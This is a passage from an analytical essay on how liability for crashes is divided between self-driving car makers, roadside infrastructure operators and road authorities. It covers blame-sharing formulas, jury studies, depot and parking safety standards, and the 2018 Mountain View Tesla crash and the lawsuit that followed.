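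The model also assumes that every accident involves a component fault, so it cannot account for a pedestrian who steps out, a van driver who leaves the hazard lights off, or a pothole.

The invented probabilities also have no unit. If they apply to a single trip, the car crashes on two trips out of five. Changing one probability changes everyone's share. If decisions failed with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3, the manufacturer's share of all accidents would roughly double, to 20 percent, even though its own component was no worse. A percentage share is therefore a poor measure of how well a company has done its job.

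### Three ways to split one crash

Gopalswamy and Rathinam cite Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) for their blame rule, but that paper proposes a different one. It measures how critical a cause was by counting k, the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause alone. The cause's degree of responsibility is 1 ÷ (k + 1), or 0 if it was not a cause.

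In a second version of the stalled van example, the IEA car has kept its own forward radar. The roadside pack misses the van, the radar software discards the echo, and the car hits the van. How much each fault contributed to the crash depends on how engineers wired the car.

If the car brakes whenever either sensor detects something, one working sensor would have prevented the crash. Each fault was therefore critical, so k is 0 and each fault has a degree of responsibility of 1. The degrees add up to 2, so they are not shares of the blame.

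If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, perhaps to avoid braking for phantom obstacles, either fault alone would have caused the crash. Repairing only one would not have prevented it, so neither fault passes the but-for test. Both are still causes under Chockler and Halpern's definition, because each becomes critical once the other is repaired. With k = 1, each has a degree of responsibility of one half.

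If the radar only fed a display and played no part in braking, its fault had no effect, so the pack's degree is 1 and the radar's is 0.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, gives shares that do add up to the whole. For blame, one imagines the faults occurring one after another, notes how much each adds to the chance of a crash when it arrives, and averages over every possible order. With two faults, A and B, where v is the chance of a crash given the faults in brackets:

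Share of A = ½ × v(A) + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)]

Each cell in this table gives the pack's figure first and the radar's second.

| How the car uses its two sensors | Equal split | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes if either detects the van | ½, ½ | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
| Brakes only if both detect it | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Brakes only on the roadside warning | ½, ½ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

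The equal split always assigns each part half the blame, even in the last row, where one part made no difference. The Shapley value avoids that mistake. It can also be calculated from crash probabilities. Suppose the car brakes if either sensor detects the van, but the radar often detects it too late. A missed detection by the pack alone leads to a crash 60 percent of the time, a radar fault alone 10 percent, and both together always. The pack's share is then ½ × 0.6 + ½ × (1 − 0.1) = 0.75, and the radar's is 0.25.

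These inputs are conditional probabilities that the 2018 formula already takes from hazard analysis, so Gopalswamy and Rathinam could keep the formula and replace the equal split for bᵢ with Shapley values.

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) proves that the Shapley value is the only way to divide a group's blame among its members that satisfies a set of desirable properties, including that the shares add up to the group's total. In the paper's example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if at least 10 of the fishermen overfish. Each expects the others to overfish anyway, so each can say that his own restraint would have made no difference. A manufacturer and a roadside operator could easily end up in much the same position if each left the backup sensor to the other. Friedenberg and Halpern first assess the group's blame, taking into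 account how costly it would have been to coordinate, and then divide it.

*Who is Responsible?* (2024) applies the Shapley value to safety violations by several machines acting together, and rescales the results so they add up to one. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers settings where chance affects the outcome, as on a road.

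None of these rules matches the law closely. Chockler and Halpern note that in American tort law a defendant's responsibility does not shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. They also discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. In their more detailed model Billy's degree of responsibility is 0, but they think a court would probably hold him partly responsible. This situation could be common with IEA because its components work in sequence. If the pack misses the van, the device never orders the car to brake, so a fault in the brakes cannot do any harm, but the equal split would still charge the manufacturer half.

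Another difficulty is accounting for the size of each fault. Chockler and Halpern imagine a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. Their basic definition and the Shapley value both treat the two people alike, because the porch would have survived either load alone. They suggest attaching weights to causes, but somebody has to choose those weights.

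Their separate measure of blame comes closer to negligence. It is the expected degree of responsibility given what a person believed beforehand or, in a legal setting, should have believed. A doctor who did not know that a drug was dangerous has no blame when judged by actual beliefs, but may have a great deal when judged by what a doctor should have believed. The 2018 formula does not take either into account, so an operator whose sensor failed a second before the crash gets the same share as one that had ignored a dead sensor for three weeks.

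### How people divide blame

Judges and jurors don't calculate Shapley values, so several groups of researchers have tested how people assign responsibility. Chockler and Halpern's definition matches people's judgments fairly well. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social-science research, Gerstenberg and Lagnado found that it predicted how people assigned responsibility within a group better than two simpler models did.

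*Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* (Pöllänen, Read and colleagues, 2020) covers more of the road system than any other experiment on self-driving cars. Each of 396 Australians read about one crash in which a car hits a pedestrian crossing at an intersection, then rated the blame of five parties from 1 (none) to 7 (a lot). Some read about a semi-autonomous car that could ask its driver to take over, and others about a fully autonomous car with no steering wheel or pedals.

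| Party | Manually driven | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or user | 5.28 | 5.43 | 2.54 |
| Pedestrian | 4.25 | 3.60 | 3.71 |
| Vehicle | 1.71 | 3.52 | 4.07 |
| Manufacturer | 1.59 | 4.08 | 5.30 |
| Government | 1.79 | 2.63 | 3.43 |

The manufacturer of the fully autonomous car received about as much blame as the driver of the ordinary one. The government's blame rating nearly doubled, although the story mentioned no defect in the road and no failure by any public body. It was also somewhat higher when the pedestrian died than when the pedestrian was unhurt.

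The total responsibility people assign also varies. Counting only the points above the minimum rating of 1, the five averages add up to 9.6 for the manually driven car and 14.1 for the fully autonomous one. *Intelligence brings responsibility* also found that when an AI assistant was active during a crash, ratings of the driver's responsibility fell by 28 points and ratings of the assistant's rose by 47. People seem willing to hold several parties highly responsible at once, which Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility also allow. A jury has to scale those judgments down if its percentages must add up to 100.

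The Australian volunteers, 71 percent of them women, were recruited through social media, email lists and a student pool, and had no experience of fully autonomous cars. *Blame of crash causation across varying levels of vehicle automation* (2019) found that 37.4 percent of undergraduates still blamed the driver even when the car did everything.

Evidence conflicts on how people divide blame when a person and a machine both make mistakes. Awad and Levine (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver was in control and the other was supposed to step in if needed, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver erred, people blamed that driver, human or machine. When both erred, they blamed the human more, by about 17 points out of 100 in the first study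 (786 participants).

Participants blamed the machine less when a human was present. In the second study, with 382 participants, a machine driving alone scored 75.6 for blame. A machine driving while a human failed to step in scored 59.5, and a machine that failed to correct a human driver scored 48.5. But the gap between human and machine varied considerably, and was only 2.6 points in the fifth and largest study, which had 2,000 participants.

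*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* also found that people mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to take over. But the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021) found the opposite, including for cars that a human supervises. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found no difference between humans and machines across three studies. Participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, and the more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. A manufacturer could not safely rely on any of these patterns in court. The question of blame would still arise under IEA when the commuter takes back the wheel.

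People can be blamed for a crash because of their job, even if they were not controlling the vehicle. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at a Japanese fire station about a crash involving a self-driving ambulance. For non-emergency driving, 21 held the crew most responsible, eight chose the system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. Those who consistently chose the crew assigned it about 85 percent of the responsibility on average. One station is a tiny sample, and the respondents were judging their own profession, but their answers were far from an equal split.

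The most direct test of equal blame comes from outside driving. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault in cases where generative AI had caused harm. The jurors also judged whether each party had contributed to the harm and whether it had a duty and the ability to prevent it. They ranked parties fairly consistently. When a juror's answers were less favorable to one party than to another, the first received at least as much fault as the second 84 percent of the time. But jurors often assigned different shares to parties they had judged identically, and the shares came within 10 points of each other in only 37 percent of such pairs.

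About 36 percent of the jurors also put some of the fault on the AI system itself. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, at least part of the AI's share went to the victim or the user instead of the company that had deployed it. Much of this was rescaling of the remaining shares, but in about a quarter of the judgments the victim or user received more blame than rescaling would explain. If jurors in an IEA case blamed "the car's computer", some of that blame could shift to the injured person or to a company that had nothing to do with the computer.

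None of these experiments included a roadside operator, so we can only guess how jurors would treat one. The government's rating in the Australian study suggests that people can blame a party in the background even when it hasn't failed in any specific way.

*Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski) found that professional judges also assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human-driven one for the same accident, based on data from 967 trial judges. In one scenario, described on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, sunlight reflected off a building and a taxi hit a pedestrian who was texting while jaywalking. On average, judges gave the taxi 52 percent of the fault when it drove itself and 43 percent when a person was driving. Cho (2026), in *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, has registered a larger experiment, with 4,200 people in its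 legal arm, to test whether explaining the purposes of tort law changes such judgments.

Under Florida's negligence rule, a nine-point difference in a pedestrian's share of the fault can decide whether they recover anything. A pedestrian with $1 million of harm and 48 percent of the fault in a crash with a self-driving taxi would recover $520,000 from the taxi's side. If a human had been driving in the same accident and the pedestrian's share were 57 percent, the pedestrian would recover nothing.

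## Dividing safety duties between vehicle and roadside before a crash

Engineers assign safety duties before a system goes into use, whereas blame is divided after a crash. They work out what could fail and how dangerous each failure would be, then make a particular part of the system responsible for preventing it. When the vehicle and the roadside equipment come from different companies, they also record which company took on which duty.

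### Hazards, ratings and goals

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, the standard whose hazard analyses Gopalswamy and Rathinam would use in their formula. Engineers start with a hazard, such as a van that accelerates on its own and hits a pedestrian, and rate it on three scales:

- Severity runs from S1 (light injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal ones).
- Exposure runs from E1 (the situation almost never arises) to E4 (it is common).
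- Controllability runs from C1 (people can easily avoid the harm) to C3 (they mostly cannot).

Together these give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D. The standard's table is equivalent to adding them up, with a total of 7 giving A, 8 giving B, 9 giving C and 10 giving D. Anything lower gets "QM", which means the company's ordinary quality management is enough. The engineers then write a safety goal for the hazard, such as limiting the van's acceleration, give the goal the hazard's level, and allocate it to a part of the system. Higher levels require stricter design and testing.

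ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed when the design isn't good enough. The radar software in the stalled-van example falls under ISO 21448 because it discarded the echo as its programmers intended. A roadside operator could keep every sensor in perfect repair and still have this problem.

### Allocating duties in a delivery depot

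Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026), in *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*, applied the ISO 26262 method to a prototype for a depot. Vans there would drive themselves between drop-off lanes, washing bays, chargers and loading docks. Pandey works at Texas A&M, where IEA began, and the design has a similar aim. It has three subsystems:

- The van keeps its factory brakes, steering and throttle. It gains a radar and camera for nearby obstacles, a radio, and a unit that carries out the trajectories it receives.
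- The infrastructure has LiDAR and cameras covering the whole depot floor. A central server predicts how people and vehicles will move, plans every van's path and sends each van a new trajectory ten times a second.
- The human interface includes a dashboard for the depot operator, a phone app for drivers, and emergency buttons that stop every vehicle within 10 m.

For each function, Pandey and colleagues asked what would happen if it were lost, excessive, insufficient or intermittent. They found eight hazards, all ending in a collision with a pedestrian. Three begin in the van, when it loses its obstacle detection, loses its brakes or accelerates unintentionally. Two begin in the radio link, when trajectories stop arriving or arrive late. Two begin in the infrastructure, when it can't sense its surroundings or makes a faulty prediction. The last is an emergency stop that doesn't work when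 needed.

Six safety goals follow. In the table below, low speed is under 10 mph and high speed is 10 to 25 mph. "Controlled" means the depot restricts people's access to the area where the vans drive.

| Safety goal | Low speed, controlled | High speed, controlled | High speed, uncontrolled | Allocated to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The van detects obstacles independently and avoids them | QM | QM | B | Van |
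| The brakes stop the van despite any single failure | QM | QM | B | Van |
| Speed and acceleration stay within set limits | A | A | C | Van |
| The radio link is robust and continuously monitored | QM | QM | A | Both |
| The infrastructure detects obstacles in the van's path | QM | A | C | Infrastructure |
| An emergency stop is always available | QM | A | C | Infrastructure |

The van is responsible for the safety goals that its own equipment can meet, and the infrastructure is responsible for those that require a view of the whole depot. Unlike the most extreme version of IEA, this division leaves the manufacturer with some responsibility for perception.

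At high speed, keeping people out lowers three of the safety goals from C to A. This is a drop of two levels on the ISO scale, the same as when exposure falls from E4 to E2, so a fence can replace a good deal of safety engineering. Low-speed operation with people walking about freely has no rating, although many depots would want to operate that way.

Pandey and colleagues give the resulting levels but not the three classes behind each one. They describe the worst case as S3 with high exposure and low controllability. If the exposure and controllability classes were both at their maximum, the total would be 10 and the level would be D, so one of them must be lower. A lawyer challenging the analysis could start by asking which class is lower and why.

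The B ratings for on-board detection and braking are also hard to justify. Pandey and colleagues explain that the van's automatic emergency braking gives some control even without the infrastructure. But the on-board detection triggers that braking and the brakes carry it out, so emergency braking wouldn't help if either failed.

None of the six goals covers prediction or planning, even though faulty prediction is one of the eight hazards. The infrastructure's functional requirements include safe planning, so that duty is assigned to the infrastructure but has no integrity level. Under IEA, a separate company would make the prediction and planning decisions, which received the largest share of the blame in the 2018 example.

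The infrastructure must also check that each new van meets the requirements before it operates. If a van with defective brakes hit a worker, the company running the infrastructure could therefore face a claim alongside the manufacturer.

### When the link fails

If trajectories stop arriving, or arrive more than three seconds late, the van stops. Pandey and colleagues base this limit on the depot's top speed of 15 mph and an on-board sensing range of 10 m, and they state that a van at that speed travels 10 m in three seconds. It actually travels twice as far:

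15 mph ≈ 6.7 m/s, and 6.7 × 3 ≈ 20 m

By their own reasoning, the limit should be 1.5 seconds, or less if the van has to stop within the 10 m rather than just start braking. The van's radar and camera would still work during the delay, which reduces the danger. Even so, someone hit two seconds after the link failed could cite the error as evidence of careless design. The allocation doesn't settle which side should be responsible for the error, because both sides share the goal for the link.

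*Automated Valet Parking Systems*, a set of requirements that the German car industry's association (VDA) issued in March 2023, sets a stricter rule for car parks. It covers systems in which the site guides an empty car at up to 10 km/h, and the car needs no obstacle detection of its own. Every 100 milliseconds the site sends the car a "driving permission", which limits the car's direction, speed and curvature and soon expires. The car checks the permission every 20 milliseconds and makes an emergency stop if it is about to run out. The site can therefore stop the car without getting a message through to it.

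No more than one second may pass between the moment the site's sensors scan the area and the moment the car must brake. VDA divides that second as follows:

| Use of the time | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Site senses the area and calculates the permission | 650 |
| Radio transmission | 30 |
| Car receives and processes the permission | 200 |
| Time left for driving on one permission | 120 |

At 10 km/h a car covers 2.8 m in that second and about 1.5 m while braking, so it stops within roughly 4.3 m. The time budget could also help divide liability after a crash, because timestamps would show whether the site or the car had been too slow.

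### Car parks and factories where the site does the driving

Driverless parking at Stuttgart airport follows this pattern. In 2019 the regional authority issued a special permit for the garage of the Mercedes-Benz Museum, where Bosch supplied the infrastructure and Daimler the vehicle technology, according to Mercedes-Benz's *Bosch and Daimler obtain approval for driverless parking without human supervision* (2019). That permit was for development vehicles. On 30 November 2022, Mercedes-Benz announced that Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority had approved driverless parking for customers' cars in the airport's P6 garage (*Intelligent Park Pilot*, 2022).

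In the service described in Bosch's *World first*, the driver books a space, leaves the car in a drop-off area and starts the parking manoeuvre from an app. If the route is clear, the driver gets a message that the infrastructure has taken control of the car. Bosch's sensors monitor the driving corridor, and Mercedes-Benz's technology turns their information into manoeuvres. APCOA runs the garage and the booking platform.

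The approval is based on a German law of July 2021 that permits Level 4 driving and a 2022 regulation setting criteria for the vehicles. It allows the system to operate, but Bosch didn't say in its announcement how Bosch, Mercedes-Benz and APCOA would share the cost of an injury. The app message would be good evidence that the driver was no longer driving, though German law generally makes a vehicle's registered keeper strictly liable for harm from its operation, whoever was in control.

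VDA is more explicit. From the first valid driving permission until at most ten seconds after the last one, the car is in a "safe driving state". During that time the site's remote operation is responsible for preventing damage from the car's movement, provided the car meets VDA's requirements. This is close to the division IEA proposed. However, a site operator facing a claim would look for a requirement the car had failed to meet, such as the agreed braking distance.

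The manufacturer and the site operator each carry out their own hazard analysis, then compare the two and document the differences. They also divide between them the maximum acceptable probability of a dangerous failure per hour, in a ratio that VDA leaves open. The resulting failure budgets could replace the invented fault probabilities in the 2018 formula, which had no unit. But a budget is a limit that a company has promised to stay under, and the real failure rate may be quite different.

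A "service provider" must coordinate all the organizations and ensure that each subsystem meets its requirements. IEA has no equivalent. A company in that role would be an obvious defendant when nobody could tell which part had failed.

In BMW's factories, a system installed on the site drives new cars from the assembly halls to the finishing area. According to BMW Group's *High-tech in production*, the company began testing this at Dingolfing in 2022, on a route of more than a kilometre. Sensors along the route supply data for a model of the surroundings, and a movement planner outside the car controls it. The system does not depend on the car's optional equipment. The Swiss company Embotech supplied parts of the system. Allinson (2025), in *Embotech implements new automated marshalling capabilities in BMW factories*, adds that Hesai makes the LiDAR units and Outsight makes the software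 that tracks cars and obstacles.

Pandey and colleagues describe ceiling-mounted LiDAR that locates each car to within centimetres, and 150-byte trajectory messages sent ten times a second. According to a product listing on SoftwareOne, a software marketplace, the top speed is 30 km/h, and the cars need no sensors and can share the space with workers and forklifts. These are sales claims, but the system is in regular use. SAAM's *Revolutionizing Vehicle Logistics* lists four BMW factories that use it, three in Germany and one in Oxford.

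Allinson (2024) reported in *BMW awarded CE certification for its iFactory autonomous car facility* that the system at Dingolfing had received CE certification. A CE mark indicates that a product meets the EU's safety requirements. It doesn't divide damages among BMW, Embotech, Outsight and Hesai, although their contracts may. BMW builds the cars, runs the site and employs many of the people who might get hurt. In Germany, statutory accident insurance generally pays injured employees and bars most claims against their employer, so disputes over blame would mostly be between companies and insurers.

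### From a closed site to a public road

These systems show that equipment outside a car can perceive the surroundings and guide the car in daily commercial use, which removes one doubt about IEA. They also show that companies will accept a written division of duties. But neither the depot study nor the two commercial systems assigns decisions to a third company's device inside the car, so IEA's three-way division remains untried. BMW plans in the long term to support the external sensors with more on-board technology, which would return some perception to the car.

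Safety duties are easier to divide on a closed site partly because few companies are involved. There are four at Stuttgart, counting the airport, and at least four in BMW's plants, while IEA's basic division has three. The companies on a closed site also choose one another, and somebody controls who comes in. A public corridor would have to accept cars from many manufacturers and could not keep out cyclists or the stalled van. The architecture that Buchholz and colleagues designed for public roads includes the road operator's traffic control centre, mobile networks, cloud servers, manufacturers' servers, map services and at least one message broker per country. 5GAA, an industry association of carmakers and telecoms companies, pointed out in *Safety Treatment in V2X Applications* (2021) that when a system combines so many elements, different safety engineers may solve the same problem in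 different ways.

Stopping is also safer on a closed site. VDA defines the safe state as a car that is stationary and secured against rolling. That works in a garage, but on a highway it leaves a stationary car in a live lane, which is how the crash with the van happened. Stopping distances are also longer on a highway. With the same one-second limit and the braking rate in VDA's guideline, a car at 100 km/h would need about 115 m to stop. If it braked twice as hard, close to the limit of tyre grip, it would still need about 75 m. Pandey and colleagues advise against operating at high speed, a range that ends at 25 mph in their paper, or among unrestricted pedestrians until further validation is complete.

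Common standards now exist for closed sites, which partly addresses Gopalswamy and Rathinam's question about whether manufacturers would agree on one. The automated parking standard, ISO 23374-1, grew out of a Japanese proposal in April 2017, according to METI, Japan's economy ministry. It was published in July 2023, according to ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2023). SAE J3292, a 504-page standard published in April 2026, covers factories, depots, car parks and charging stations, according to DIN Media's *Automated Vehicle Marshalling System* (2026). Under SAE J3292, a central server detects objects and guides the vehicles using only two types of message, one for each direction, according to SAE International's *Automated Vehicle Marshalling System* (2026). The parking standard took about six years from proposal to publication, which suggests that a standard for open roads, with more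 parties and higher speeds, would not come quickly.

*Automated Vehicle Marshalling* (Schiegg, Sepulcre and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of site-controlled driving the first functionally safe service based on vehicle communication. It, too, limits such driving to geofenced areas, where software prevents vehicles from operating beyond a set boundary.

### What an allocation can prove in court

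Suppose a hazard analysis for the road in the stalled-van example had made the roadside company responsible for detecting stationary vehicles. The injured man could use the analysis in a negligence claim against the company, because it would show that the company had foreseen the danger and accepted the job of preventing it. The manufacturer could also use it in a recourse claim against the company.

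However, the allocation, like a contract between the companies, would not bind the man. The depot study requires vans to detect obstacles without relying on the infrastructure, which might even support his argument that the car should have had its own forward radar. American courts usually treat meeting an industry standard as evidence of care, but rarely as conclusive evidence. VDA warns that following its recommendations does not absolve anyone of responsibility.

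A car owner who uses a driverless garage is in a different position from the man in the van, because VDA assumes the owner has an agreement with the service provider. The agreement could limit what the owner can recover for a dented car, as far as consumer law allows, but it would not bind a pedestrian hit by the car on the ramp.

Integrity levels indicate how carefully each side had to work, not how to divide the blame after a crash. The depot's infrastructure has level C for detecting obstacles, and the van has level B for its brakes. If only the brakes failed, the infrastructure's higher level would be no reason to blame its operator. Investigators need records to find out which side failed.

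VDA requires both the car and the site to record enough data to reconstruct their behaviour after an incident, partly to answer questions of liability. The storage period was still under discussion in 2023, with a minimum of one week after the owner gets the car back. The depot server has to keep only the last ten seconds of the depot's state, so that it can restart after a power failure. An injured person who took a month to find a lawyer might find that the evidence was gone, unless someone had reported the incident in time to preserve it.

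## When the physical road is at fault

A self-driving car depends on lane markings, pavement and barriers as well as its own equipment, and a public body usually owns the road. If a faded lane line or broken barrier contributes to a crash, the road authority may deserve some of the blame. Whether it has to pay depends on sovereign immunity and its exceptions, which vary from place to place. A 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, tested those exceptions. A Tesla's driver-assistance system steered the car into a concrete barrier whose crash cushion was already broken.

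### When a public body has to pay

American states have waived their immunity by statute for certain kinds of claim, and an injured person's claim must be one of these. In California and Texas, the injured person generally has six months to notify the public body of the claim, compared with two years to sue a company over the same injury.

In California, the usual claim is that public property was in a dangerous condition. The injured person has to prove that:

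- the property posed a substantial risk of injury to people using it with due care in a reasonably foreseeable way;
- this condition caused the injury;
- the risk of that kind of injury was reasonably foreseeable;
- a public employee carelessly created the condition, or the public body had notice of it early enough to protect people.

Notice may be actual, meaning the authority knew of the danger, or constructive, meaning the danger was so obvious and had lasted so long that a careful authority would have found it. Vague complaints may not count as notice. At a trial over a pedestrian's death on Highway 9, a lawyer defending the California Department of Transportation (Caltrans) pointed out that the spot had no accident history and said, "Generally complaining about the road is not notice," according to the Press Banner.

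Even with notice, the authority can escape liability by showing that it acted reasonably, given how much time it had and what a repair would have cost.

The requirement of due care could make it harder for people injured by self-driving cars to win claims against a road authority. Suppose a careful human driver could follow a worn lane line but a car's software could not. The authority could argue that the road was safe for careful users and that the software was at fault. The injured person could reply that self-driving cars are now foreseeable users of the road.

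California also has design immunity, which protects a public body when the danger comes from the road's design. Someone with authority must have approved the plan before construction, and there must be substantial evidence that the plan was reasonable. The immunity does not cover poor upkeep, and a public body can lose it if physical conditions change and make the design dangerous. Most road plans predate self-driving cars, so a public body could claim immunity for a lane layout that the cars' software misinterprets. It is unclear whether the arrival of these cars would count as a change in physical conditions.

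Texas starts from immunity and waives it more narrowly. *Investigate Potential Connected and Automated Vehicle (CAV) Liability Issues Within TxDOT*, by Stoeltje, Hwang and colleagues, describes two grounds for a claim against the state's transport department, TxDOT: harm caused by an employee's wrongful act in operating a vehicle or equipment, and harm caused by the condition or use of property. The injured person generally has to prove that the authority actually knew about an ordinary road defect. For an excavation or obstruction on the road, which Texas calls a special defect, they need only prove that the authority should have known. Claims over a broken sign or signal depend on whether the authority had notice and then took too long to fix it.

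Texas also limits the state's liability to $250,000 per injured person and $500,000 per event. California has no general cap, though neither state allows punitive damages against a public body.

In England, a highway authority must maintain the road under section 41 of the Highways Act 1980. If an injured person proves that the authority failed to do so and that the resulting danger caused the injury, the authority has a defence under section 58 if it can prove that it took reasonable care, for instance with records of regular inspections and prompt repairs. The court considers the kind of traffic the road carries, what the authority knew or should have known, and whether it put up warnings while a repair was pending.

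But the English duty to maintain a highway does not include providing signs or painted warnings. The House of Lords held this in *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004), where a driver who had come over the crest of a hill and hit a bus argued that the council should have painted a warning on the road. Suing over a pothole is therefore much easier in England than suing over a missing marking, although the marking might matter more to a self-driving car.

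| | California | Texas | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the claim | Dangerous condition of public property | Statutory waiver of immunity | Duty to maintain the highway |
| Burden of proof on notice or care | Injured person proves notice, unless an employee created the danger | Injured person proves knowledge or notice; the type depends on the defect | Authority proves it took reasonable care |
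| Cap on damages | None in general | $250,000 per person for the state | None |

### The crash in Mountain View

On the morning of 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, was driving to work on US Highway 101 in a Tesla Model X. Autopilot, the driver-assistance system also involved in the Benavides case, was keeping the car in its lane and controlling its speed.

Ahead of him, an exit lane for State Route 85 split off to the left. A gore, a wedge of pavement marked with white lines, separated the exit lane from the through lane, and a concrete barrier stood at its far end. About seven seconds before the impact, the Tesla began steering left into the gore. Three seconds later it no longer had a vehicle ahead to follow, and it sped up. It hit the end of the barrier at about 71 mph, then struck two other cars and caught fire. Bystanders pulled Huang out, but he died in hospital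 of his injuries from the impact.

The car had not detected Huang's hands on the wheel for the last six seconds. Worn paint may also have contributed. The Mountain View Voice reported that faded lane lines led the software off course. In response to the lawsuit, Tesla said that Autopilot was especially unlikely to work as intended where markings are worn or lanes branch off. It added that the car had swerved at the same place on earlier trips and that Huang had corrected it each time. If that is true, both the manufacturer and the driver had reason to expect trouble there.

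The barrier's crash cushion (or attenuator) is a steel device that slows a car gradually by collapsing on impact. A Toyota Prius had hit it 11 days earlier and left it fully collapsed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major accidents, reconstructed what happened next in *Addressing Systemic Problems Related to the Timely Repair of Traffic Safety Hardware* (2019).

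| Date in 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 March | The Prius hits the cushion. The California Highway Patrol attends but does not tell Caltrans about the damage |
| 20 March | Two Caltrans workers find the damage, and their supervisor tells them to put up cones and barricades |
| 21–22 March | Storm patrols occupy the crew, and the local depot has no spare cushion |
| 23 March | Huang hits the collapsed cushion while the supervisor and crew are off work |
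| 26 March | Caltrans installs a replacement |

The Prius driver was driving faster than Huang, at more than 75 mph, but he survived with a broken finger and a small tear in the lining of his aorta. Data from the Prius showed that the working cushion had spread the impact over a longer time and reduced the forces on him. The comparison is imperfect because the cars and drivers were different, but according to the Mountain View Voice, NTSB thought Huang would likely have survived if Caltrans had repaired the cushion.

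In *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as Autopilot steering into the gore because of its limitations and Huang not responding. NTSB attributed his inaction to distraction, probably by a game on his phone, and to relying too much on Autopilot. His family denied that he was playing a game. NTSB also found that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash.

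NTSB treated the broken cushion separately, as a contributor to the severity of Huang's injuries. It blamed the cushion's condition on the highway patrol's failure to report the damage and on "systemic problems" in Caltrans's maintenance division. The cushion played no part in steering the car off course, so for liability purposes it could be a but-for cause of Huang's death without being a cause of the crash.

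NTSB criticised Caltrans for more than one late repair. Caltrans had needed to repair this cushion more than twice as often as any other at a left exit in its Bay Area district. Another driver had died there in November 2015, when the cushion had been out of action for more than 45 days. Caltrans did not repair damage from January 2017 until April. Its own rules required repairs within a week, and required each district to have contractors on call for when its crews could not keep up. NTSB found no sign that Caltrans had used such contractors to replace cushions, and concluded that its repair programme was ineffective. ABC7 News later reported steps to improve the tracking of repairs, including staff training and changes to the maintenance manual.

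### The family's case against Tesla and the state

Huang's wife and children sued Tesla and the state in April 2019. They alleged that Autopilot was defective and that the car lacked effective automatic emergency braking. They also claimed that Caltrans had led motorists into "a trap" by leaving the cushion unrepaired and giving no warning, according to KQED's *Lawsuit Blames Tesla, Caltrans for Death of Driver in U.S. 101 Crash* (2019).

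Tesla settled on 3 April 2024, denying liability. Court documents filed the day before the trial was due to start did not include the amount, according to the Associated Press article *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* (2024). The family then went to trial against the state alone.

Opening statements took place on 24 April. The family's first witness was a Caltrans maintenance superintendent, according to the minutes of the Santa Clara County Superior Court (2024). The family's exhibits that day included Caltrans's protocol for damaged safety devices, the photographs its workers had taken on 20 March, and a log of work and patrols near the cushion. The patrols were relevant to constructive notice because a crew passing between 12 and 20 March might have seen the damage. The court admitted only one page of the 34-page log that day.

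The judge had ruled that Caltrans could not argue that Huang would have died even if the cushion had been working, which gave the family an advantage on causation. Caltrans instead disputed whether the accident was foreseeable. In closing arguments, its lawyer conceded that inattentive or drunk drivers might hit the cushion, but said nobody could have foreseen that a partly automated car would steer itself into the gore and speed up.

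Kelly, Cheng and McDevitt's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Cure the Defect Caused by Caltrans' Improper Argument* (2024) objected that this misstated the law. The family's lawyers wrote that only the general character of the harm has to be foreseeable, and that the judge had already rejected Caltrans's request to tell jurors to consider the precise manner of the injury. The judge declined to correct Caltrans's argument in front of the jury, ruling that the lawyers had objected too late. The family had the stronger legal argument. If every new kind of driving error counted as unforeseeable, a road authority could use the novelty of self-driving cars as a defence for years.

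The jury began deliberating on 22 May. According to Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Special Verdict Form* (2024), filed on 28 May, jurors had to work through these questions about the road, stopping as soon as an answer defeated the claim:

1. Was the property in a dangerous condition?
2. Did the condition create a reasonably foreseeable risk that this kind of injury would occur?
3. Did Caltrans have notice for long enough to have protected against it?
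4. Was the condition a substantial factor in causing Huang's death?
5. Was Caltrans's failure to do more reasonable, given the time it had and the cost?

The scanned form has a mark beside "no" at the third question, an answer that ended the case in the state's favour under the form's instructions. It also implies that the jury had answered yes to the first two questions, and so had rejected the argument about foreseeability. Jurimatic's online case summary, *Sz Huang et al vs Tesla Inc. et al*, reports a verdict for Tesla on 28 April 2024. That cannot be right, because Tesla had already settled and the jury did not start deliberating until 22 May.

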